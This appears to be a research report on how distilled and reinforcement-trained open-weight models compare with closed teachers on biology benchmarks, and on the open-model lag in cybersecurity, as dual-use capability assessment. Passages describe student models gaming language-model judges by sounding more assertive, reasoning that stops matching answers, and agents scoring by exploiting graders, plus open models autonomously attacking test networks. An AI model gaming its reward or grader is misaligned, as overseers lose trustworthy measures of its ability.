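Other biological tasks are easy to check. A question about a database has a recorded answer, a program can verify much of sequence analysis, and hospitals keep the diagnoses of past patients. Developers can filter out a teacher's wrong outputs on these tasks and reward a student's correct attempts, much as they do in programming. Nearly all the evidence about student and teacher models in biology comes from such tasks.

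### Biomni-R0: ahead of its reported teacher

Aviary, a 2024 project from the research organisation FutureHouse, used imitation, further training and majority voting on biology tasks. Its agents, built on small open models, matched or exceeded agents built on the leading closed models of the time on several tasks. But a win that depends on voting doesn't show that the open model is more skilled than the closed one.

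Biomni-R0 gives better evidence. Biomni, a Stanford project that builds AI agents for biomedical research, released it in September 2025 with a technical report by Ryan Li, Kexin Huang and colleagues. Its two student models started as the open-weight models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. According to *Biomni-R0* (2025), a web summary of the work, the researchers first trained them on high-quality runs by Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4. They then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. The teacher's identity is less certain than the scores because it comes from this secondary account.

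*S1-NexusAgent* (2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reproduces the technical report's percentage scores. Every model in the table ran in the same Biomni agent with the same kinds of tools.

| Task | Qwen3-32B before training | Biomni-R0-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 (reported teacher) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the gene behind a patient's illness | 6 | 34 | 30 | 40 |
| Choosing a gene-editing delivery method | 70 | 80 | 35 | 0 |
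| Sequence questions | 52 | 80 | 86 | 72 |
| Database questions | 20 | 74 | 52 | 54 |
| Rare disease diagnosis | 3 | 67 | 60 | 63 |
| Linking genetic variation to a gene, version 1 | 20 | 58 | 50 | 62 |
| Linking genetic variation to a gene, version 2 | 70 | 86 | 78 | 74 |
| Linking genetic variation to a gene, version 3 | 62 | 80 | 68 | 62 |
| Ranking genetic variants | 16 | 73 | 60 | 63 |
| Choosing genes for a screening experiment | 26 | 36 | 38 | 56 |
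| Average | 34.6 | 66.9 | 55.7 | 54.6 |

The larger student beat its reported teacher on eight of the ten tasks and GPT-5 on seven. Its gain was 153% of the teacher's original lead.

The delivery-method task inflates that figure. GPT-5 scored zero on it, while the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 60%, so GPT-5 more likely refused or answered in the wrong format than lacked the knowledge. Without this task, the student averages 65.3%, compared with 60.7% for GPT-5 and 58.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The student still leads, but the share of the gap recovered falls to about 127%.

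The delivery-method task also carries too much weight for its size. Biomni's documentation puts the test at 433 questions, and the published percentages imply that only about ten are on delivery methods, while most other tasks have about 50. If every question counts equally, the student scores roughly 65% and the teacher 57%. The 95% interval for this lead is about 2 to 15 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The student leads GPT-5 by about 6 points, with an interval that starts near zero.

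The smaller student averaged 58.8% on the full set, 3 points above its reported teacher. After the same correction, which excludes the delivery task, it averages 56.4% and scores below the teacher.

Some of the larger student's gain probably came from learning to use the tools. Its score on rare diseases rose from 3% to 67%. Each answer must give the disease's number in a medical catalogue, which is hard for a model to remember but can be looked up. A model that knows a lot of medicine could fail nearly every question until it learns to search. The student had practised in Biomni's environment during reinforcement learning, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was a general-purpose model. The same practice might have raised the teacher's score too.

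Compared with the closed models, the student did worst at choosing genes for a screening experiment, the task in the set that most resembles planning new research. It gained only 10 points from training and finished 20 points behind GPT-5.

A newer closed model soon did better on the same questions. *S1-NexusAgent* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.1% with the paper's own scaffold, about nine points above Biomni-R0-32B. The model and the scaffold both changed, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

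*S1-NexusAgent* also describes a less successful student. The developers ran DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight teacher, eight times on each task and kept the best run, which gave them 500 examples. They trained Qwen3-8B on these and several thousand general examples, then applied reinforcement learning on 839 tasks. The student's average rose from 33.6% to 42.4%, against the teacher's 61.1%, closing 32% of the gap. Biomni-R0's smaller student started from the same model and finished 16 points higher. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a student will catch up with its teacher, even on questions with known answers.

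### ClinSeek: how far imitation alone can go

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinSeekAgent*, tested a student that had no reinforcement learning. They recorded OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol as it searched hospital records to answer 3,000 questions, and trained the open-weight Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the recordings. They tested the student, ClinSeek, on 500 new questions that required predicting what belongs in a patient's record, such as the diagnoses or the next laboratory tests. All the models had the same tools and could see only records from before a cut-off time.

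The score, called F1, penalises both wrong items and missing ones:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that it found. If a patient has four diagnoses and a model lists six, three of them correct, its precision is 50%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 60%.

| Task | Student before training | ClinSeek | GPT-5.6 Sol (teacher) | Claude Opus 5 |
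|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 28.4 | 41.7 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Laboratory tests | 16.5 | 40.4 | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| Microbiology tests | 19.5 | 27.1 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Procedures | 17.9 | 41.3 | 45.5 | 20.5 |
| Transfers between wards | 15.1 | 27.4 | 27.3 | 22.0 |
| Average | 19.5 | 35.6 | 38.8 | 31.6 |

The student closed 83% of the gap to its teacher. It matched the teacher on transfers and did worse on the other four tasks, as the theory of imitation would predict.

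ClinSeek also beat Claude Opus 5, which was not its teacher, by 4 points on average, but this is weak evidence of greater medical skill. The lead comes entirely from the questions on procedures, where ClinSeek scored twice as high. On the other four tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 34.4 and ClinSeek 34.2. The older Claude models in the study also scored far below GPT-5.6 Sol on procedures, so ClinSeek may have picked up its teacher's way of answering these questions. ClinSeek had also trained on questions from the same benchmark.

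Wu and colleagues found that after training, the student wrote complex database queries for 53% of questions, up from 0.8%. It also read twice as large a share of the available tables, and consulted imaging reports or discharge notes for 74% of questions, up from 12%. A teacher's recorded runs can demonstrate these working habits well, and such habits can make a large difference to a capable model. On a related test, Claude Opus 5 scored 63.9 when it could base each search on the results of the previous one, and 58.5 when it had to request everything at once.

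### OwkinZero: closed models beaten without a teacher

An open model can also outperform closed models without distillation. In *OwkinZero*, Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on drug discovery questions using only reinforcement learning. Their company, Owkin, built the questions from experimental data, patient data and public databases. Most questions have two possible answers, so random guessing scores about 50%.

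The researchers trained the main models on seven sets of questions and kept an eighth set only for testing. They counted closed models' refusals as wrong answers, which lowered the scores of o3-mini and GPT-4o to about 10% on a set about possible drug targets. The third column below leaves that set out.

| Model | Average over eight sets | Average without the set affected by refusals | The set kept for testing only |
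|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 60.2 | 59.6 | 78.3 |
| OwkinZero-32B | 78.4 | 77.9 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 59.5 | 58.8 | 74.3 |
| o3-mini (closed) | 55.1 | 61.4 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 52.3 | 58.4 | 72.6 |

Refusals account for about 7 points of OwkinZero's 23-point lead over o3-mini. The remaining 16 points are too large a gap to be due to chance, given the thousands of questions in the larger sets. But training lowered the model's score on the one type of question it wasn't trained on, where it scored below both closed models. The smaller OwkinZero model's score fell even further, from 70.0% to 55.5%.

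The gains were also uneven. OwkinZero-32B scored over 98% on two question sets, but only 50.8%, no better than guessing, on another about gene activity in different cancers. Scores close to 100% are surprising for questions drawn from noisy biological measurements. The model may have learned some real biology, or it may have picked up patterns in how Owkin chose the right and wrong options. A test written by another laboratory from different data would help distinguish these explanations.

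OwkinZero had no teacher, so it has no gap to recover. It shows that a developer can sometimes skip distillation if a large supply of checked answers already exists.

### Fewer results in chemistry

*S1-NexusAgent* reports a test on ChemBench, a set of questions covering nine areas of chemistry, that changed only the model carrying out each step of a plan. Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with Qwen3-8B lowered the score by 10.6 points. Using the trained student instead of Qwen3-8B recovered 6.5 of those points, or 61% of the gap. The student still worked within the full system, so this result doesn't measure how well it would do chemistry alone. A January 2026 study of hazardous chemistry found that distillation alone recovered about 39% of the gap between an open model and a closed one.

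### When a model stands in for the experiment

Laboratory experiments are slow, so researchers have tried to reward student models without running new experiments. One option is to use data from past experiments. *PertMind* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model on recorded data about how cells respond when scientists disturb them. The model predicts whether a measurement will rise, fall or stay the same, and earns a reward if its prediction matches the data.

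This reward is based on real measurements, but it covers only experiments that someone has already run. With three possible answers, lucky guesses are common, so the reward can go to poor reasoning. *PertMind* therefore first trains the model on a small set of its own answers that passed five checks, so that it starts with better-organised reasoning.

*rbio1* (2025), from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, replaces the measurements with a predictive model of cells. The student gets a higher reward when its answers agree with that model's predictions. The predictive model can predict the results of experiments nobody has done, and running it costs almost nothing, but its accuracy can become a new limit on the student's accuracy.

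Suppose a predictive model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. A student that always agrees with it collects the full reward and is right 80% of the time. Another student is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the predictive model. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The better student earns only 74% of the reward, so training would push it towards the less accurate answers. The student is in effect imitating the predictive model as a second teacher. A weak student can still learn a lot this way, but to surpass the predictive model, the student needs some real measurements or several predictive models that make different mistakes.

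Open-ended answers need a more flexible grader, usually another language model. Owkin's *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery* describes a panel of language-model judges that reward proposals for new drug targets. The judges rate qualities such as novelty, scientific rationale and how quickly a treatment could reach patients, but they cannot determine whether the proposed drug would work.

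A student trained against such judges may learn to score higher without becoming more accurate. In the OwkinZero study, Bigaud and colleagues had a language model compare pieces of reasoning. When they read its choices themselves, the model seemed to choose assertive answers more often, with fewer words like "maybe" and "perhaps". If that judge supplied the reward, a student could raise its score just by sounding more certain, and a novice would find its mistakes harder to notice.

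The OwkinZero models trained on several kinds of question answered more of them correctly, but the judge didn't prefer their reasoning to the same degree. Their reasoning also matched their final answers less often than before. Bigaud and colleagues treat this evidence as anecdotal, partly because a judge that can't answer a question may be unable to assess the reasoning behind an answer.

A teacher's outputs are also hard to filter when a task has no single correct answer, as with long research reports. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained an open student to write such reports, first by imitating GPT-5 and then by reinforcement learning. For short questions, the researchers discarded GPT-5's runs that ended in a wrong answer. For long reports, they checked only the format and the use of tools, so GPT-5's mistakes could pass to the student. During reinforcement learning, the grading criteria changed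 as the student did, which makes them harder to exploit than a fixed list.

Some training schemes combine checks against known answers with a language model's judgment. *KlinikeBench* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to interview simulated patients. The researchers collected runs from 27 configurations of leading models and kept those that reached the correct diagnosis, used the required tools and asked every necessary question. The diagnosis had a known answer, while a language model judged whether the questions had been asked. Claude Opus 4.6 then played both the patient and the judge during reinforcement learning, so its quirks could affect both the conversation and the reward.

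To check whether a student model is improving at biology, a laboratory could run experiments on a small sample of its answers at each stage of training. If the judge's scores kept rising while the share of successful experiments stayed flat, the student would be learning only what the judge rewards. A risk assessment that uses a language model to grade long biological answers could be misled in the same way, especially if the student trained against a similar grader.

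### What do these tests say about dangerous capability?

One view is that assessors should worry about success on checkable tasks, because searching databases, reading the literature and following up unexpected results are useful in harmful research as well as in medicine. ClinSeek learned such skills from a closed model's runs, and Biomni-R0 outscored its reported teacher. People with laboratory training might need a model only for this desk work and could supply the practical skill themselves. On this view, tests of the closed teacher no longer give an upper bound for an important part of harmful research.

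The opposing view is that these tests leave out the hardest part. epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026) summarises a later paper on the Biomni agent, which matched senior scientists at diagnosing rare diseases. The agent still could not do most physical experiments, and a scientist had to check its work for plausible-looking mistakes. A novice could not do that checking. OwkinZero's losses on unfamiliar questions also suggest a gain on one biological task may not carry over to another. OpenAI's version of gpt-oss nearly matched o3 on short biology questions but was less reliable in extended work.

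Even a correct answer may be weak evidence of ability. *BiomniBench* warns that an agent can reach the right result from memory, by exploiting the scoring, or through faulty reasoning that happens to produce the right number. A test that scores only results can also mark a valid but unusual analysis as wrong. *BiomniBench* therefore scores each step of the work, which better indicates whether a student could handle a new problem but again depends on a grader's judgement.

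The two views differ mainly over whether a malicious user would be held back by finding and analysing information or by a lack of practical skill. Biomni-R0's lead over its reported teacher matters a great deal in the first case, but a higher score on database questions changes little in the second. The published comparisons can't settle this because they don't include people doing laboratory work. The view that practical skill is the obstacle fits the evidence on whole projects better, but it gives no reason to treat a closed teacher's scores as an upper limit on how well a distilled model can find and analyse information.

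Tests with checkable answers may also become less useful for comparing student models with their teachers. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a set of investigations using biological data, three closed models scored between 79% and 81% in November 2026. As closed models approach full marks, students have less room to score higher, and any important difference is more likely to appear in work that is hard to grade. A more informative experiment would record how many novices complete harmless laboratory tasks with the student's help and how many do so with the teacher's.

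## How close to the frontier could a distilled open model come?

A distilled open model can overtake its teacher and still trail the frontier, because closed developers keep improving their models while the student is in training. In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly three to six months behind the best public closed models on general tests, and four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. With a gap that short, a student can reach a dangerous level of skill soon after closed models do.

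### A student can pass its teacher and still be behind

Suppose the best closed model scores 60 on some test, and the frontier rises by 2 points a month. A developer trains a student on this model and releases it four months later. Further training has taken the student 3 points above its teacher, to 63. By then the newest closed model scores 68, so the student trails it by 5 points. As a formula:

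gap at release = (monthly gain × months since the teacher) − lead over the teacher

Here the student trails the frontier by 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 points, or two and a half months of progress. It would need to beat its teacher by more than 8 points to take first place.

The gap grows after release because the student's score stays the same while the frontier rises. If the developer releases a new student every four months, its best model is 5 points behind on release day and 13 points behind just before the next release. The measured gap therefore depends on the date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December.

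Closed developers also have models they haven't released. If a company's best internal model is two months ahead of its best public one, the student in the example trails the internal model by 9 points.

A student's lead over its teacher also means less if the teacher was already behind the frontier. OpenAegis clearly outscored its teacher, GLM 5.2, on CyberGym, but GLM 5.2 was about four months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. CyberForge's best student only matched a small closed model. The student in the hazardous-chemistry study recovered about 39% of the gap, so it was still behind its teacher and even further from the frontier.

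### When does overtaking matter for risk?

Whether a student exceeds its teacher matters most when the teacher is just below the level assessors consider dangerous. Suppose that level is a score of 70. If the teacher scores 90, a student that scores 75 is over the threshold, and the 15-point gap between them matters little. If the teacher scores 68, assessors may have judged it safe, but that judgment would not hold for a student that scores 71.

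An assessor who wants to rely on the teacher's result therefore needs a margin at least as large as the lead a student might gain. OpenAegis led its teacher by about 15 points, though under conditions that favoured OpenAegis. The margin also has to cover measurement error. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 68 has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the teacher's true score might be above 70.

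A modest lead over o3 could therefore have mattered for the release of gpt-oss, whereas a model distilled from Astra could be dangerous even if it were far less capable than Astra.

The same example gives the time defenders have to prepare. If someone always has a new student ready, the first one crosses a threshold this long after the first closed model:

preparation time = months since the teacher − (lead over the teacher / monthly gain)

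The gap is then 4 − 3/2 = 2.5 months. Without the 3-point lead, it would be four months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards.

A model well behind the frontier, as GLM-5.3 is in cybersecurity, can still do serious damage. A summary dated 29 October 2026 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

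### The overall gap in 2026

Researchers usually measure open models' lag behind closed ones by finding the first public closed model that matched an open model's score. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines scores from many tests. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

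Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, on its index since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap on the same index at 5 points on 1 September, after several strong open releases.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found a longer lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

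| Source | Date | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | average of the best | general | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | average of the best | general | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | 6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | 3 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cybersecurity | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
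| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | simulated network attacks | nearly 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are less precise than they look. Closed models improve in jumps, so an open model's score often falls between the scores of two closed models. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in April 2026, between GPT-5's 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 in November. That put it between five and eight months behind. The confidence interval for its score ran from about 148 to 159, which includes the 158.2 that GPT-5.5 scored three days later.

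A lag measured in months also doesn't account for how fast the frontier is moving. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. That was a shorter lag than before, but Mowshowitz added that "the months are denser now". If the frontier speeds up from 2 points a month to 4, a three-month lag becomes a 12-point gap in ability, while a five-month lag used to be a 10-point gap.

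Public tests probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this finding. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test of translating software into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. But scores on GPQA are also close to the maximum, which makes models hard to tell apart, so the difference between the two results may not be entirely due to one test being public and the other private.

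Other errors understate what open models can do. Testers who use an open model through an outside hosting company may get a degraded version. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and says this probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

### A wider gap in cybersecurity

UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that the institute measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

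Those results compare GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen in cybersecurity. The institute warned that open models might not make similar jumps. A test of Kimi K3 soon afterwards supported that warning.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model. The testers used ExploitBench, in which a model gets a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and must build the most powerful attack it can. They also used the 32-step network attack that UK AISI had given to GLM-5.2. The table's average ExploitBench score for closed models comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

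| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the target | not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in the network attack | step 11 | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

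K3 was much closer to the frontier in other work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the narrow skill of building the visible part of websites. In the same month, K3 scored less than half the average of the leading closed models on another narrow skill.

K3's zero for full control reliably indicates a large gap, but it is weak evidence that K3 couldn't do it at all. A model with a 7% chance of success on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty. K3's one complete network attack matters more for risk. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it network access. If its true success rate is one in ten, seven private attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success.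 However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alert.

Lower prices can partly make up for the lag. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About 70 V4-Pro runs would therefore cost as much as one Claude run. Extra runs only help on steps the cheaper model can sometimes complete, and V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model in cybersecurity.

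Distillation may explain why K3 was weaker in cybersecurity, as the headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. CAISI and UK AISI turned off the closed models' system safeguards for these tests, but the public versions keep them on. A student trained on the public service would therefore learn less of the teacher's skill in attack work than in ordinary programming, and would have to develop the rest through its own training.

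The best open model overall is no longer necessarily the best in cybersecurity. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the new model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. This should lower the risk from people who use the model as released, but it offers less protection against groups that train the model further, because they can try to restore the lost skill.

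### What is known about biology?

The cybersecurity figures can't be used to estimate capability in biology, and UK AISI says its results support no inference about other subjects. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biology questions, but it measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models did, which increases what a malicious user can get from it, whatever the model's level of skill.

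CAISI's science tests come a little closer to measuring ability, though they mix biology with chemistry and physics. On FrontierScience, a set of problems at the level of international science olympiads, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. The standard errors are about 3 points, so only the gap with Mythos Preview is fairly clear. The questions are also short-answer, and in the gpt-oss study, scores on such questions were a poor guide to performance on longer work.

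UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that closed models outperformed experts with doctorates at three biology tasks: writing laboratory protocols, solving laboratory problems and answering open-ended questions. The report puts the general lag of open models at four to eight months. If the lag were the same in biology, open models would have reached that level by about June 2026, even if none had overtaken its teacher. This is a rough guess, and it depends on assuming that the general lag applies to biology, which UK AISI warns against.

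### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the US government attributes much of their progress to distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The three US agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the activity, which they put at billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

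The volume of data shows that these companies thought distillation was worthwhile, but not how much of their models' ability came from it. Billions of tokens can have a large effect late in training. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. But a few billion tokens are a tiny part of a large model's pretraining data.

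Some of the advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but all three came out in August or September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, so the advisory may be wrong only about the dates.

The developers give more credit to their own training. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied adding such text on purpose. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model had the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Maier writes that Moonshot credits K3.1 Pro's improvement to much more reinforcement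 learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

Z.ai's account and the advisory's could both be true, because post-training means everything a developer does after pretraining, including reinforcement learning and training on another model's outputs. The agencies say Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared.

Independent writers tend to treat distillation as important but insufficient. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges Moonshot to be closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining, as one would expect if teachers had helped mainly with the later stages. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It also argues, citing Nathan Lambert, that a developer still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to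 get good reasoning in many settings.

The two contributions are hard to separate in Kimi K3. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 became public about five weeks before K3 did. That is too short to pretrain a model of K3's size, so Moonshot probably added any Fable 5 data near the end of training.

On the Progress Index, K3 scored below Fable 5. K3.1 Pro, which has the same base and much more reinforcement learning, scored 337. That is above Fable 5, because no public closed model had reached 337 before Fable 5.1 came out in September. If the advisory is right that Fable 5 was K3's teacher, K3.1 Pro overtook its predecessor's teacher. It was still 31 points behind Fable 5.2 in December. Moonshot may also have trained K3.1 Pro on outputs from newer closed models, in which case reinforcement learning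 doesn't explain all of the improvement.

If distillation is the core of the strategy, blocking it should widen the gap within a few model generations. Blocking it would slow the companies less if their own reinforcement learning matters more. Anthropic's newer countermeasures against distillation will test which explanation is right, but K3.1 Pro came out too soon after them to show the effect.

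### What could narrow or widen the gap?

Reliable verifiers should help open developers most in programming and cybersecurity. In a post for Interconnects, Lambert expects open models to stay close behind in coding because developers have plenty of public code and can check answers automatically. Verifiers should help open developers less in biology.

Closed developers have more computing power. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, combined. If distillation cut a developer's computing needs to a quarter, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times, which is still large. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat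 as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), a November article in Tom's Hardware, says the lag could reach nine months and points to chip supply and a crackdown on distillation.

Reaching a narrow goal takes less computing power than reaching a general one. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller Qwen models reduced the computing power needed several-fold on GPQA's science questions and more than a hundredfold on the mathematics test MATH. A group that wanted a model for one hazardous task might therefore get closer to the frontier on that task than the general figures suggest. This would work better for tasks that resemble MATH, with familiar methods and checkable answers, than for tasks that depend on broad knowledge or long practical work. OpenAI's specialised gpt-oss, for example, gained little on cybersecurity tasks of the second kind.

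Better public teachers would also help students. If a closed developer keeps its best model to itself or a few customers for three months, distillers have to use an older one, which adds 6 points to the gap in the earlier example. Strong open-weight models can partly replace closed teachers. They will never be ahead of the open frontier, but a student can learn from their token probabilities as well as their text.

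The size of the gap also depends on which companies publish their weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases and that Meta has switched between open and closed ones. If the Chinese developers had kept their 2026 models closed, Ergo would probably have had the open-weight lead on Raschka's index, and the lag would have been nearly six months instead of three.

Closed developers can use the same training methods as the makers of open models, and can use them first. In the earlier example, further training gave the student 3 extra points. If the closed developer gets the same 3 points from that method, its newest model scores 71 instead of 68, and the student is 8 points behind instead of 5, the same gap as if neither had used the method. Epoch AI argues more generally that an efficiency improvement helps the developer with less computing power catch up only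 if it helps that developer more.

Closed developers may also pull ahead by using their best models to do AI research, since they can run more copies of stronger models than their competitors can. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged this effect noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. If it raised the frontier's pace from 2 points a month to 3, the student in the example would be 9 points behind the frontier at release, assuming the same four-month delay and 3-point lead over its teacher. Both the frontier and the student would cross any fixed danger threshold sooner. Defenders would have three months to prepare between the two crossings, only two weeks more than at the slower pace.
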